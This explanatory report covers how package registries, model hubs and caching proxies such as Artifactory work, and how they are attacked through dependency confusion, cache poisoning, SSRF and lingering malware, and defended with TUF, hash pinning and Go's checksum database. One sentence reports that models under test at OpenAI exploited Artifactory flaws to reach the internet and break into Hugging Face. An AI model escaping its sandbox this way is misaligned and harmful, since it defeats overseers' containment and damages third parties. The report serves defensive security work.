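# Protecting package registries and model hubs when access runs through proxies such as Artifactory

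## How registries, model hubs and caching proxies work

A package registry is a public service that stores and serves software packages, which are bundles of code that programmers publish for others to reuse. PyPI does this for Python, npm for JavaScript and Maven Central for Java. A model hub does the same for AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face is the best known. A typical program depends on dozens or hundreds of packages, which depend on others in turn, so installing it means downloading a lot of code from people the user doesn't know.

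Many companies and AI laboratories keep their machines from contacting public package registries and model hubs directly. Instead, they run a caching proxy, a server that fetches files for its clients and keeps copies. JFrog's Artifactory and Sonatype's Nexus are two widely used products. Engineers who run them use "artifact" to mean any stored file that goes into software or runs as part of it, such as a package, a container image or a model. They use "upstream" to mean the public registry or hub the proxy fetches from.

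### What the public services store, and who can publish

*Dispatch from PyPI Land* (Maria, 2026), by PyPI's first support specialist, reports that the service has over a million users and over 700,000 projects. PyPI (2025) counted 2.56 trillion requests in 2025, an average of 81,000 a second.

PyPI's *Common questions* defines a project as a name and everything under it, a release as one version of a project, and a file as what a user downloads and installs. A release often has several files because different operating systems and processors need different builds.

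Almost anyone can publish on PyPI, which requires a verified email address and two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) but doesn't require anyone to approve the code before it goes live. Whoever registers a name first owns it, though PyPI refuses names that clash with Python's standard library, look too much like an existing project, or have been prohibited by its administrators. An owner can add maintainers, who may upload releases but cannot delete anything or add collaborators. If an owner deletes a project, the deletion is permanent and any other user can take the name. A company that still has the old name in its build scripts could then install a stranger's code.

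Hugging Face stores each model or dataset in a repository named in the form organisation/name, and anyone with an account can create one. Like Git, the version-control system for source code, the repository records each change as a new commit with its own identifier. Anyone who holds the account's password or an access token with write permission can publish to the repository.

### From a name to a file

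An install command gives the installer only a package name and perhaps a version. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API* is the current specification for how the installer uses these to find a file. The installer first normalises the name by converting capitals to lower case and replacing every run of dots, hyphens and underscores with one hyphen. It then requests the project's page from the index. The page lists the project's files, each with a download address and usually a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The installer picks the newest version that satisfies its constraints and the file that fits the machine, then downloads that file from the listed address.

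The specification does not restrict where files are hosted, so a file can be on a different server from the page. PyPI itself serves its index from one host and its files from another. PyPI provides the hash so that users can verify that a download matches what the maintainer uploaded. This works well when the user got the hash from PyPI. If the hash and the file both arrive through the same intermediary, however, comparing them will catch a damaged download but not an intermediary that has changed both.

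### One package request through Artifactory

Artifactory sorts its contents into three types of repository. A local repository holds the organisation's own private artifacts. A remote repository caches one upstream, such as PyPI. A virtual repository combines several of the others behind a single address, so developers only have to configure that address. According to JFrog's *Virtual Repositories*, administrators can change which repositories it combines without reconfiguring any client. Google Cloud has the same three types, called standard, remote and virtual.

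Suppose a developer wants to install pandas, a data analysis library, using pip, Python's standard installer. Following the instructions in JFrog's *PyPI Repositories*, she has replaced PyPI's address in pip's settings file with the address of her company's virtual repository, which includes her user name and token.

pip starts by requesting the project page for pandas, and Artifactory has to produce one. For local repositories it computes the list of files itself. For the remote repository it keeps a copy of PyPI's page, and the copy has an expiry time. As Russell (2019), in *Metadata Retrieval Cache Period*, explains, Artifactory serves the copy as it stands until that time runs out (ten minutes in his example) and after that downloads a fresh one first, which causes a slight delay. It also merges the version lists of the member repositories into one, a step that Harel and Klein (2025),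 in *ARTIFACTORY*, describe.

pip, not Artifactory, chooses the version. It reads the merged list, picks a release, and sends a second request for one file. Artifactory looks for the file in a fixed order: local repositories, then the caches of the remote repositories, then the upstreams. If a colleague installed the same file last week, Artifactory finds it in the cache and sends no request for it to PyPI.

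If the file isn't already in its cache, Artifactory opens its own connection to PyPI, logs in if an administrator has stored credentials for that repository, downloads the file, caches a copy and sends it on to pip. pip checks the hash and installs the package. To the developer, this differs from a cached download only in speed. According to JFrog's *Remote Repositories*, Artifactory by default keeps a "not found" answer for half an hour, stops trying an upstream for five minutes after ten failed retries, and stores cached artifacts indefinitely.

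The fixed order has an exception. When a client requests the latest version, Artifactory checks every member repository, including upstreams, even if it has already found a local copy. In an example from JFrog, a company has uploaded version 0.0.1 of its own package, hello1234, to its local repository, and the public registry has a hello1234 at version 0.0.2. A developer who installs hello1234 without specifying a version gets the public version, 0.0.2. JFrog's remedy is an exclude pattern, a rule that stops the remote repository from supplying anything under that name. The same command then installs 0.0.1.

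JFrog presents this as a matter of configuration, but it is also how dependency confusion works, an attack in which a public package takes the name of a private one and ends up on the victim's machine instead. Google Cloud points out that pip cannot control the search order when a company configures private and public repositories side by side. The proxy is the better place to set that order, and both Google's product and JFrog's let an administrator rank some repositories above others.

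### What changes for a model

A request for a model follows the same route, but the client is Hugging Face's Python library. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes a set-up in which one environment variable replaces the Hub's address with Artifactory's, and the variable that normally holds a Hugging Face token holds an Artifactory token. The remote repository accepts only the Hub as its upstream.

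Models have revisions instead of the version numbers that packages use. A revision can be a branch, a tag or a commit identifier. A branch such as "main" changes whenever the owner uploads something, so two requests for the same model a week apart can return different files. A full commit identifier always points to the same files. The client builds the download address from the repository name, the revision and the file name.

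A proxy that caches model files may still send the Hub many requests. The Hugging Face plugin for Pulp, another repository manager, keeps copies of model files but forwards metadata requests to the Hub in real time, according to the project description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms.

Models can also be much larger than packages. PyPI limits a file to 100 MiB unless the project has an exemption. According to JFrog, a single fine-tuned language model can take up 70 GB, more than 600 times that limit. The client usually downloads the whole folder of a model's files, and JFrog's instructions raise the client's download timeout to 86,400 seconds, or one day. Some datasets on the Hub only point to files on other hosts, and Artifactory does not cache those.

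### Why organisations put a proxy in the middle

JFrog's *Package and Repositories Use Cases* reads like marketing for a product the company sells, but the public services' own records support much of its argument.

A caching proxy speeds up builds by downloading a file from the public registry the first time someone requests it, then serving later requests from a nearby server. Artifactory also stores only one copy of each distinct file, however many people request it.

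Availability probably matters more. For about two weeks in August 2026, some users got intermittent errors when downloading files from PyPI. PyPI traced the errors to a misconfigured cache node at Fastly, which delivers its files, and also found several older bugs in its own settings. A team that already had its packages in its own cache would have had little reason to notice. It would also have little reason to notice if an owner deleted a package it had cached.

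The public services also limit usage. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes limits on how many requests a user or organisation may make in five minutes. The Hub returns an error once a limit is exceeded. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, asks infrastructure providers that hit its limits to get in touch, partly to work out where caching would help. Without a cache, a laboratory that starts a thousand identical jobs at once would quickly hit such limits.

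An administrator can also use the proxy to control which packages come in, by blocking direct access to the public registries at the network level so that every package has to come through the proxy. JFrog sells two further checks. Curation compares a requested model or package with a catalogue before the download, and Xray scans it afterwards. Exclude patterns cost nothing extra, but they don't restrict administrator accounts, which can see every item, so they have no effect on a build server that runs under one.

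The proxy also logs who downloaded what. When a package turns out to be malicious, the security team's first job is to find the machines that downloaded it, and a central log lets them search in one place instead of checking each machine. The log is less useful if many machines share one login.

AI laboratories run code written by models in containers that are supposed to have no free access to the internet, but that code still needs packages. OpenAI designed its research containers to get packages from internal servers, including Artifactory, so that no container would have to contact a public registry.

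### What a live proxy has to hold

A remote repository starts empty and fetches each artifact when a client first requests it, whereas a mirror copies a registry ahead of time. PyPI puts the storage for a full mirror at over a terabyte and growing. Because a remote repository fetches on demand, the proxy needs outbound access, the ability to open connections to the outside, whenever a client requests something that isn't cached. This gives a machine with no internet access of its own an indirect form of access, since its requests can cause the proxy to connect to an outside server. Administrators can set a remote repository to offline, and Artifactory then serves only what is already in the cache.

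A proxy's outbound access often extends beyond a single registry such as PyPI. A package index may list files on any host. For Go modules, Artifactory by default follows links in a module's metadata to wherever the source code is hosted. The allow list for those downloads permits every external source until an administrator narrows it, for example to GitHub.

The proxy often holds credentials for its upstreams as well, because private repositories require a login and some public services give paying accounts higher limits. JFrog's *Resolve Hugging Face Models From Private Repositories* tells the administrator to create a token on the Hub and paste it into the remote repository's settings. It calls for a read token, so a thief could download private models with it but not replace them. A riskier option lets Artifactory send a repository's credentials to any host the upstream redirects it to.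 Some upstreams do not work without this option, and JFrog's instructions for Oracle's Maven repository call for it.

A single proxy server stores private code and passwords to outside services, and it can connect to the internet. Every build machine in the company installs what this server supplies.

### Three paths of harm

A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-82329, is a public label for one known vulnerability, so vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they are referring to the same flaw. JFrog is one of the organizations authorized to assign these identifiers, and it does so for flaws in its own products. A severity score, usually from 0 to 10, rates how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. Advisories group these scores into low, medium, high and critical.

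A proxy can cache a malicious artifact from upstream even when it works as designed. If someone publishes a malicious release on PyPI, one developer's request pulls it into the cache, and later clients download it from an address that the company's machines trust. The proxy stores artifacts indefinitely, which helps in an outage but also means that the cached copy stays after PyPI removes the release. Flaws in the proxy can make it easier to get malicious artifacts into the cache. CVE-2026-69105, which JFrog disclosed in August 2026, could let an attacker with no login add untrusted package content, a form of cache poisoning.

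An attacker can also take over the proxy itself. CVE-2026-82329, which JFrog published on 28 August 2026 and rated critical, could give administrator rights to anyone who can reach the server over the network, even without an account, under the default configuration. An intruder with those rights can read private artifacts, replace trusted ones and use the server's outbound access, so taking over the proxy also opens the other two attack paths.

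On the remaining path, a client uses the proxy to reach out to something it should not. For example, CVE-2026-65925 allowed a user with permission to read from a remote repository for Cargo, Rust's package manager, to make Artifactory request unintended addresses and return the response. This is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). JFrog rated the flaw medium, which is reasonable for a company whose developers can browse the web anyway. But the rating does not reflect the risk on a network where the proxy is the only way out. OpenAI ran such a network in July 2026, when models under test exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the public internet and then broke into Hugging Face.

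## 2008 to 2020: Verifying packages when the mirror cannot be trusted

Linux users in the 2000s often didn't know who operated the server their software came from, unlike a company that runs its own proxy. A Linux distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, is an operating system assembled from thousands of packages, and most distributions relied on outside organisations to host copies of those packages on servers called mirrors. The package manager, which downloads and installs packages, runs with full control of the computer, so one bad package from a mirror could give an attacker the same control.

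Researchers developed ways for the client to use digital signatures to check the files it received, whoever had delivered them. A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. A mirror copies signed files but doesn't have the private key, so a client that checks signatures will detect any file the mirror alters.

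### A mirror run by a company that did not exist

In *A Look In the Mirror* (2008), Cappos, Samuel and colleagues tested how easily a stranger could become an official mirror. They invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, with a website and a fictitious administrator, leased a server for $200 a month, and offered mirrors to Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE. All five accepted, and clients, including military and government computers, soon began downloading from the server. The researchers ran these public mirrors honestly and kept them up to date. According to a comment on Slashdot's *Package Managers As Achilles Heel*, apparently theirs, they tested attacks only on separate mirrors and clients of their own.

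They also examined ten package managers. They assumed an attacker who could answer a client's requests but had no signing key and knew of no flaw in the newest version of any package. Three of the ten (Pacman, ports and Slaktool) checked no signatures, so a mirror could send them any program. YUM and urpmi checked a signature on each package but not on the list describing them. A mirror could therefore edit the list so that a harmless package appeared to require a vulnerable one, and the client would install both.

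APT, APT-RPM and YaST had the strongest design. They checked the signature on a top-level file containing hashes of the package lists, which in turn contained hashes of the packages, so one signature covered the whole collection. But even these three accepted an old copy of the collection with its original signature.

To estimate the possible harm, Cappos and colleagues recorded 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror and assumed that an attacker could exploit 25 randomly chosen outdated package versions. If the package manager let the attacker mix old packages from different dates, the mirror could have compromised about 900 clients, roughly a quarter of the number for the weakest package managers. If all the packages had to come from the same date, the number fell below 500. With a signed top-level file and protection against old copies, it fell to zero.

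These numbers are rough. The log didn't show whether a client was updating a package or installing it for the first time, and attacking with old packages mostly works only on first installations, so 900 and 500 are upper limits for the traffic the researchers saw. But they also counted everyone behind a shared IP address as one client, which may have made the counts too low. The ranking of the designs seems more reliable than the figures.

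### Why a valid signature on an old file is not enough

A signature proves who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is the latest version. *Attacks on Package Managers*, by Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, uses the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Suppose its developers fix a security hole and the distribution publishes a new signed package list with the fixed version. The previous list still has a valid signature, so a dishonest mirror can keep sending it, and the client will see no sign that a fix exists.

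In a replay attack, the mirror sends the client an older package list than one the client has already received. Most package managers in the study would not downgrade an installed package, so this attack worked only when the user installed a package that wasn't already installed. In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps sending the list that was current when the attack began. The client never receives an older list than the one it has, but it misses every later security fix. All ten package managers were vulnerable to freeze attacks.

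A client can defend against replay by storing the date or version number of the last list it accepted and refusing anything older. APT, APT-RPM and YaST already had a date in the signed file and only had to compare it. This doesn't help against a freeze, because the list isn't older than the last one, so the publisher has to put an expiry date in the signed file and regularly sign a fresh copy. A client that receives an expired list can detect a problem, but can't distinguish an attack from a mirror failure.

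HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, stops an outsider from tampering with a download on its way from the mirror, but the mirror itself can still send any file.

Not everyone thought the problem was serious. A reply on a Debian mailing list, *Re: A Look In the Mirror* (2010), held that a "proactive" user could mitigate all of it by comparing installed packages with Debian's public list of known vulnerabilities. That works for users who do it, but millions of machines update unattended. *Package Managers Still Vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, February 2009) reported that most major distributions had begun work on fixes, but some of the most popular still did not fully protect their users.

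### The Update Framework

All of the defences above depend on the publisher's private key being safe. In August 2008, attackers broke into Fedora's package-signing server. Fedora issued a new key, but delivered it in a package signed with the old one, which the attackers might have had. Around the same time, an attacker at Red Hat got malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, signed with the company's key. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe inside special hardware, but this hardly helped because the attacker already had the signatures and there was no secure way to withdraw them.

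*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) recounts both incidents and presents The Update Framework (TUF), a design meant to stay safe even after an attacker steals some of the keys. TUF grew out of the updater for Tor, the anonymity network. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file.

| Role | What its signed file lists | Where the keys belong | What an attacker can do with this role alone |
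|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The valid keys for all four roles | Offline | Replace every other key and send malicious files |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file on offer | Offline | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot | The current version of each targets file | Offline where practical | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | Online, for automatic signing | Freeze clients until another signed file expires |

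TUF gives less power to keys that are more exposed. The timestamp file needs a new signature very often, so its key stays on a connected machine, where theft is most likely, and has very little power. The root keys have the most power and rarely leave storage. To get a malicious file accepted without the root keys, an attacker must control the targets, snapshot and timestamp roles and be able to answer the client's requests. If a project keeps the snapshot and timestamp keys on one server, a break-in there exposes both, leaving the targets keys as the only real obstacle.

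Under the TUF specification, a client starts an update from a root file that came with the software. It looks for newer root files one version at a time, and accepts each only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys have signed it. It then downloads the small timestamp file and checks its signature, version number and expiry date. The timestamp file gives the hash of the snapshot file, the snapshot file gives the version of the targets file, and the targets file gives the hash and size of the package. The client stops downloading at the listed size, so a mirror can't fill the client's disk with endless data. The installer gets the file only if the hash matches.

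In the OpenSSL example, a mirror's replay attack fails because the version numbers in the old files are lower than those the client has recorded. A freeze attack works only until the timestamp file expires. Samuel and colleagues suggest an expiry of one to two days for that file if mirrors copy the repository daily, and possibly several years for the root file. The snapshot file guards against a mirror that combines files from different dates, such as a current program and an outdated library it depends on. All of these protections depend on the client's clock being right, because an attacker who can set it back can make expired files look current.

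### How much a threshold helps

TUF also lets each role require signatures from several keys. If the threshold is three of five designated keys, the client rejects any file signed by fewer than three, so someone who steals two keys cannot forge a file that the client will accept. The project can also lose two keys and still sign.

If a role has n keys and needs t signatures, and a thief has the same independent chance p of stealing each key, then the chance that the thief gets enough of them is the sum, for every k from t to n, of

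C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys out of n. Take five keys, a threshold of three, and a 5% chance of theft for each key:

- exactly three stolen: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.001128
- exactly four stolen: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.000030
- all five stolen: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

The total is 0.00116, or about 0.12%. A single key would have a 5% chance of failing, so the threshold cuts the risk by a factor of about 43.

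That factor depends heavily on the keys being independent. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with many keys will probably store them together, which makes them no safer than one key. Keys can also share a weakness if the same software generates them. In 2008, Debian had to repair its version of OpenSSL because it had been generating predictable keys, and any five keys made with it would all have been weak. If there is a 1% chance of an event that exposes all five keys, the overall risk rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from that event. Adding a sixth or seventh key would barely change this. Samuel and colleagues recommend storing the keys in separate places and generating them with different software, which would help more.

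The 5% is also only an assumption. They consider the probability of a key's theft too difficult to determine and don't estimate it. The formula is useful for comparing arrangements, but not for calculating how safe a registry is.

### Hash pinning and the first download

Developers can get some of this protection without the registry's help by pinning hashes, which means recording the hash of each expected file and refusing any file that doesn't match. Projects usually keep these hashes in a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package they use and is stored with their source code. npm writes a lockfile automatically, and Go's equivalent is go.sum. pip can enforce hashes but doesn't require them by default.

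Pinning works well against a proxy or mirror that later starts serving altered files. The hash is already in the project, so the intermediary can't change it along with the file.

Recorded hashes do not protect the first download. Cox and Valsorda (2019) note in *Proposal* that when a developer added a package to a Go project, the go command trusted whatever arrived and recorded its hash. If someone had already poisoned the proxy's cache, the go command would record the attacker's hash in go.sum and check later downloads against it. Every upgrade carries the same risk. A team that keeps its hashes stable by not upgrading will miss security fixes, much like the victim of a freeze attack.

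### Go's checksum database

Cox and Valsorda proposed to close the gap with a database that acts as a go.sum file for every public Go module ("module" is Go's word for a package). When someone first requests a version of a module, the database fetches it, records its hash, and gives every client that hash from then on. They define a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets, so authors don't have to manage signing keys and can't quietly change a version after releasing it.

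A single database would be an attractive target, so the design doesn't require clients to trust the server that runs it. The records form an append-only log, in which removing or changing an entry can be detected. The server hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash represents the whole log. It signs that hash together with the number of records.

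According to The Go Blog, the go command checks two proofs before it adds a line to go.sum. An inclusion proof shows that the record is in the log. It needs only the neighbouring hashes along the path to the top of the hash tree, about 20 for a log of a million records. A consistency proof shows that today's log contains everything in the log the client saw before, unchanged and in the same order.

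These proofs make a false entry hard to hide, but they don't prevent the server from writing one. Any auditor can find a false entry in the public log. The server could instead keep a separate log for one victim, but it would have to show that log to the victim forever and never show it to anyone else. One slip would give the victim two signed statements that contradict each other. Cox and Valsorda considered using three or five independent servers and accepting a hash when most of them agreed, but rejected the idea because it would cost more and still wouldn't reveal an attack that had succeeded.

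The operator of Source Spotter, an independent auditor of the database, found a drawback to this permanence. *Verifying Go Reproducible Builds* describes entries added by mistake that nobody can now remove.

### Who checks by 2026, and what a proxy does to the checks

Among the programming-language registries, Go has gone furthest in verifying packages. The `go` command has consulted the checksum database by default since version 1.13, released in 2019. Valsorda claims in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* (2026) that Go has the best package integrity of any language. He helped design the system, but it's hard to name another language that gives every user the same check without any set-up.

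PyPI has moved much more slowly. Samuel and colleagues built a trial version of TUF for it in 2010, when it had about 8,000 libraries. With a separate role for each library, the snapshot file was about 1.5 MB. At that rate, today's 700,000 projects would need around 130 MB. To limit this growth, *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), a formal proposal to bring TUF to PyPI, groups projects into shared bins. PyPI would sign automatically, and developers would do nothing new. The plan protects against dishonest mirrors and a compromised PyPI delivery network, but not against a break-in at PyPI itself.

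The plan went on hold in early 2019 for lack of money, and the Python Software Foundation later found the funds. In *PEP 458 current status and next steps (feedback requested)*, contributors who had worked on it for two years asked how to make the changes easier to review. EuroPython's *It's happening TUF joins PyPI Warehouse* (2024) confirms that TUF was still not in production on PyPI in July 2024, though gradual integration was starting there and at RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. In February 2026 the proposal's official status was still "Accepted", not the "Final" that Python uses for finished work. PyPI does now accept provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where a file came from, and rejects any whose signature it can't verify (PyPI, 2024).

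For most Python users, the main protection is still an encrypted connection to PyPI and the hashes on its project pages. With a caching proxy, pip's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, so pip can confirm that it has reached the company's Artifactory server, but not that Artifactory got the file from PyPI unchanged. A lockfile with hashes from a trustworthy source still works through a proxy, as long as the proxy doesn't alter the files.

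Signed lists are harder to pass through a proxy. A virtual repository in Artifactory serves a merged list that no upstream has signed, so the proxy has to either pass each signed list through unchanged or sign the merged list with the company's own key. If it uses the company's key, clients are trusting the proxy's operator, and an attacker who takes over the proxy may get the key too. A proxy that loses contact with its upstream for a week will also serve files past their expiry dates, which a client that follows TUF will refuse. Companies run a cache partly to get through such outages, so some will be tempted to turn off the expiry check.

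Go's designers planned for proxies from the start. A Go proxy may relay requests to the checksum database, and it can't forge the records because they are signed. Athens' *Proxying a checksum database API* describes how this works in Athens, an open-source Go proxy. If a proxy doesn't relay these requests, the go command contacts the database directly. Where the proxy is the only way out of the network, that connection fails and so does the build. An administrator can exempt private modules from the check by name, which also keeps their names from leaking to the public database. A cruder solution is to turn off the database check altogether. *GOSUMDB Environment* explains that Go then accepts every module it doesn't already recognize.

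Even this arrangement had a flaw. Go (2026) disclosed that the go command accepted any successful reply from the checksum database as confirmation, without checking that it contained an entry for the requested module. A malicious proxy couldn't forge an entry, but it could bypass the check by returning a reply without one. Users with honest proxies weren't at risk, but the database exists so that users don't have to trust their proxy. The flaw also affected downloads of Go's own compiler and tools. OSV's *CVE-2026-42501* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists it with a date of 7 May 2026 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Go versions 1.25.10 and 1.26.3 fix it.

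### What the checks leave open

All these methods compare a file with what the publisher released, so a harmful file passes if the publisher released it. In the online discussion of *PEP 458*, a member of Python's security response team wrote that they knew of no case in which anyone had corrupted PyPI's stored files in a way that TUF would detect. Meanwhile, people were uploading and downloading malicious packages with valid metadata every day. Most of the organisations this contributor knew of were turning to private mirrors of selected packages, some of them probably running on Artifactory. Those organisations again have to trust the intermediary to judge which packages are safe, though TUF and Go's database had tried to remove the need to trust it.

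The checks also do not restrict outbound access, because they run on the client after the proxy has already connected to the internet and fetched a file. They protect a client that wants the right file from a proxy that might send the wrong one. An attacker who controls the client and wants to use the proxy's internet connection can skip them.

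## 2021 to 2025: Malicious public packages that enter through a proxy

Even a proxy with no flaws can deliver a malicious package, and signature and hash checks won't stop one that its publisher actually released.

Malicious packages often attack during installation. Many packages run a set-up script as soon as the installer unpacks them, with all the permissions of the person or server installing them. A malicious package can therefore steal a build server's passwords even if no program ever uses it. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that 580 of 846 malicious packages attacked during installation. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) puts the share at 94.4% in a newer sample.

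Many malicious packages are typosquats, new projects with names very close to those of popular ones. Others are new versions of a trusted package, released by someone who has stolen a maintainer's credentials. Dependency confusion requires neither a typing mistake nor stolen credentials, and its success depends largely on how a company configures its proxy.

### Birsan's test of dependency confusion

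In the second half of 2020, the security researcher Alex Birsan searched for the names of packages that companies had written for their own use. According to SecurityWeek's *Software Dependencies Exposed Microsoft, Apple to High-Impact Attacks*, he found them on GitHub, in forum posts and in the script files of public websites, where build tools had accidentally included lists of dependencies. Hundreds of the JavaScript names were still unclaimed on npm, so he uploaded his own packages under those names. He later did the same on PyPI and RubyGems.

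When it ran, each package sent Birsan the user name, machine name and current folder so that he could work out which company had installed it. Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* counted more than 200 packages, each with between 100 and 1,000 versions.

More than 35 organisations installed at least one of Birsan's packages, among them Apple, Microsoft, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix and Uber. Most had over 1,000 employees. About 75% of the reports Birsan received came from npm packages, mainly because JavaScript names were the easiest to find. All the organisations had permitted security testing through public reward programmes or private agreements. The total doesn't show what share of companies were vulnerable, because it leaves out failed attempts.

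Birsan published his results on 9 February 2021 and earned more than $130,000 in rewards, including $40,000 from Microsoft. Part of the problem was already known. Arcjet's *What is a dependency confusion attack?* cites CVE-2018-20225, which covers how pip gives a private index and PyPI equal priority.

Criminals also used this method. In December 2022, people who installed a preview build of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, received a malicious package from PyPI with the same name as one of PyTorch's dependencies, torchtriton. According to Google's *Supply chain security for Go part 2* (2023), the package did everything the original did but also ran a program that could read login information. Microsoft (2026) found another campaign in May 2026, run by one operator through three npm accounts.

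### A private 1.2.0 and a public 99.0.0

Suppose a company keeps version 1.2.0 of a private Python package, acme-billing, in a local repository, and an attacker uploads version 99.0.0 of a package with the same name to PyPI. A developer runs `pip install acme-billing` without specifying a version.

If a developer's settings list the company's index and PyPI side by side, pip checks both and installs the highest version, as Willison (2021) warned. A virtual repository without any special rules gives the same result, because the proxy merges the two version lists and pip requests the attacker's 99.0.0. The proxy searches the local repository first, but this doesn't help because that repository has only 1.2.0, so the proxy gets 99.0.0 from PyPI.

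An administrator can rank the local repository above the remote one. If the local repository contains the name, the proxy then builds the list from that repository alone, so pip sees only 1.2.0. This protection fails if the private package is missing, perhaps because someone deleted it or stored it in a repository that the virtual address doesn't include. UnveilTech's *Dependency confusion* (2026) notes that products such as Artifactory and Nexus typically fall back to the public registry when they find no internal match, and pip would then get 99.0.0.

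An exclude pattern for acme-billing on the remote repository is stricter. If the private copy is missing, the build fails, which is inconvenient but safe. The weakness is that someone has to add every new private name. A company that starts all its private names with "acme-" can cover them with one pattern, but this also blocks any genuine public package with the same prefix.

Neither rule protects a developer who runs pip at home directly against PyPI. To cover that case, the company can register the name on PyPI and upload an empty placeholder, though this makes the name public. npm has a neater solution in scopes, prefixes such as @acme that belong to one account. Arcjet recommends reserving the scope and configuring each project to tie that scope to one registry. A company that uses a scope only internally should still register it on npm before someone else does. The packages in Microsoft's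 2026 case were spread across nine organisational scopes.

The table compares these set-ups for the same request.

| Set-up | Versions pip sees | What pip installs | What pip installs if the private copy is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged list, no rules | 1.2.0 and 99.0.0 | 99.0.0 | 99.0.0 |
| Local repository ranked first | 1.2.0 | 1.2.0 | 99.0.0 |
| Exclude pattern on the remote repository | 1.2.0 | 1.2.0 | Nothing, and the build fails |
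| Company owns the public name, with a 0.0.1 placeholder | 0.0.1 and 1.2.0 | 1.2.0 | The harmless placeholder |

Using an exclude pattern together with a reserved name protects installs both at the office and at home. Hash pinning would also block the switch to version 99.0.0, but only until someone upgrades and records new hashes.

### Malware that outlives its removal

When PyPI removes a malicious release, copies can survive elsewhere. *IntelliRadar* (2024) notes that mirrors receive no formal notice of removals. In Artifactory, the cached project page soon expires and the fresh one no longer lists the release, so a new installation will normally pick another version. But the cached file remains, and an installer that follows a download address saved in a lockfile can still fetch it months later. The hash will match because the lockfile recorded the malicious file's hash.

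Administrators can't rely on registry deletions to decide what to remove from the cache, because a missing entry on a project page doesn't show whether the package was malicious or its owner had lost interest. They need a separate list of known malware to compare with the cache.

To measure how much malware survived on public mirrors, Guo and colleagues collected 2,035 malicious PyPI packages and searched 14 mirrors for them. Tsinghua University's mirror had 1,661 (82%), Beijing Foreign Studies University's had 1,638 and Tencent's had 1,362. Kakao's mirror in South Korea had 224, and Alibaba's cloud mirror had five. Guo and colleagues explain that some mirroring methods, including those built on a tool called Bandersnatch, may not copy deletions. The gap between Tsinghua and Alibaba suggests that mirror operators can avoid hosting most of these packages.

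The 82% is probably too high for malware in general. Guo and colleagues collected many of their samples from mirrors, including Tsinghua's, because PyPI had already deleted them. A package that was no longer available anywhere was unlikely to be in their collection.

Guo and colleagues also examined download records for 861 malicious packages. For 72% of them, more time passed between discovery and the last download than between release and discovery, and two packages were still being downloaded about 1,500 days after discovery. They present this as evidence of persistence, but the records cover downloads from PyPI's own servers, so they probably reflect slow removal at PyPI more than anything the mirrors did.

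Later studies still found malicious packages on mirrors. *IntelliRadar* reports over 1,000 on Chinese mirrors in 2024, and *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports over 4,500 on major PyPI mirrors in January 2026. The two studies used different detection methods, so the increase may not be real. A company's caching proxy will hold far fewer malicious packages than a full mirror, but each one is there because a client requested it.

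A cache can also hide malware from reviewers, as happened with Go's public module mirror. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes a module called boltdb-go/bolt, which imitated the popular database module boltdb/bolt and contained a backdoor that let its author run commands on the victim's machine. The mirror cached version 1.3.1 in November 2021. The attacker then changed the version's tag on GitHub to point to clean code, so anyone who read the source there saw nothing wrong, while the go command kept downloading the backdoored copy. The mirror was still serving that copy when Boychenko published his report in February 2025.

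The mirror worked as designed. Google's policy is to keep serving the cached copy of an openly licensed module even if the author deletes the original. Go's checksum database didn't help, because everyone was getting the same backdoored code. Boychenko still considers unchangeable versions a net benefit, since they also prevent an attacker from altering a good release later. That seems right, but reviewers then have to inspect the files they will install, not the source repository. He names no victims, and the 8,367 packages he mentions depend on the genuine module.

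### Deciding what the proxy may admit

An allowlist, the strictest admission rule, limits the proxy to packages that someone has approved. It stops nearly all typosquats, because nobody will have approved the misspelled name. But if approval covers every version of a package, a malicious new version still gets in. Approving versions individually means someone has to review every upgrade of perhaps hundreds of packages, and developers will look for ways around a slow reviewer.

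A malware feed, by contrast, blocks packages already known to be harmful. Suiche counted about 226,000 malicious-package records for npm and PyPI in the public OSV database in May 2026. Administrators can use a feed to screen new requests and clean the cache. A feed's weakness is delay, because somebody has to discover each package first. *IntelliRadar* lists many malicious packages that OSV and the security company Snyk were slow to identify.

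With quarantine, the proxy fetches a new artifact but withholds it until a scanner or a person has examined it. Guo and colleagues found that scanners based on fixed rules often flag normal packages for opening network connections, and that some scanners read only the setup script and miss code hidden elsewhere.

A company can run a much more sensitive scanner than a public registry can, because it has far fewer packages to check. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports two 37-day trials of the same detector. To screen 91,949 packages from PyPI, the researchers had to limit false alarms to 0.1%, which produced about two a day. For a multinational company that used 1,596 packages, they accepted a rate of 10% and got 1.24 false alarms a day, which an analyst can check in a few minutes.

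The remaining rule is a waiting period, called a cooldown. The proxy withholds every new release until it has been public for a set number of days, which gives people time to find the malicious ones.

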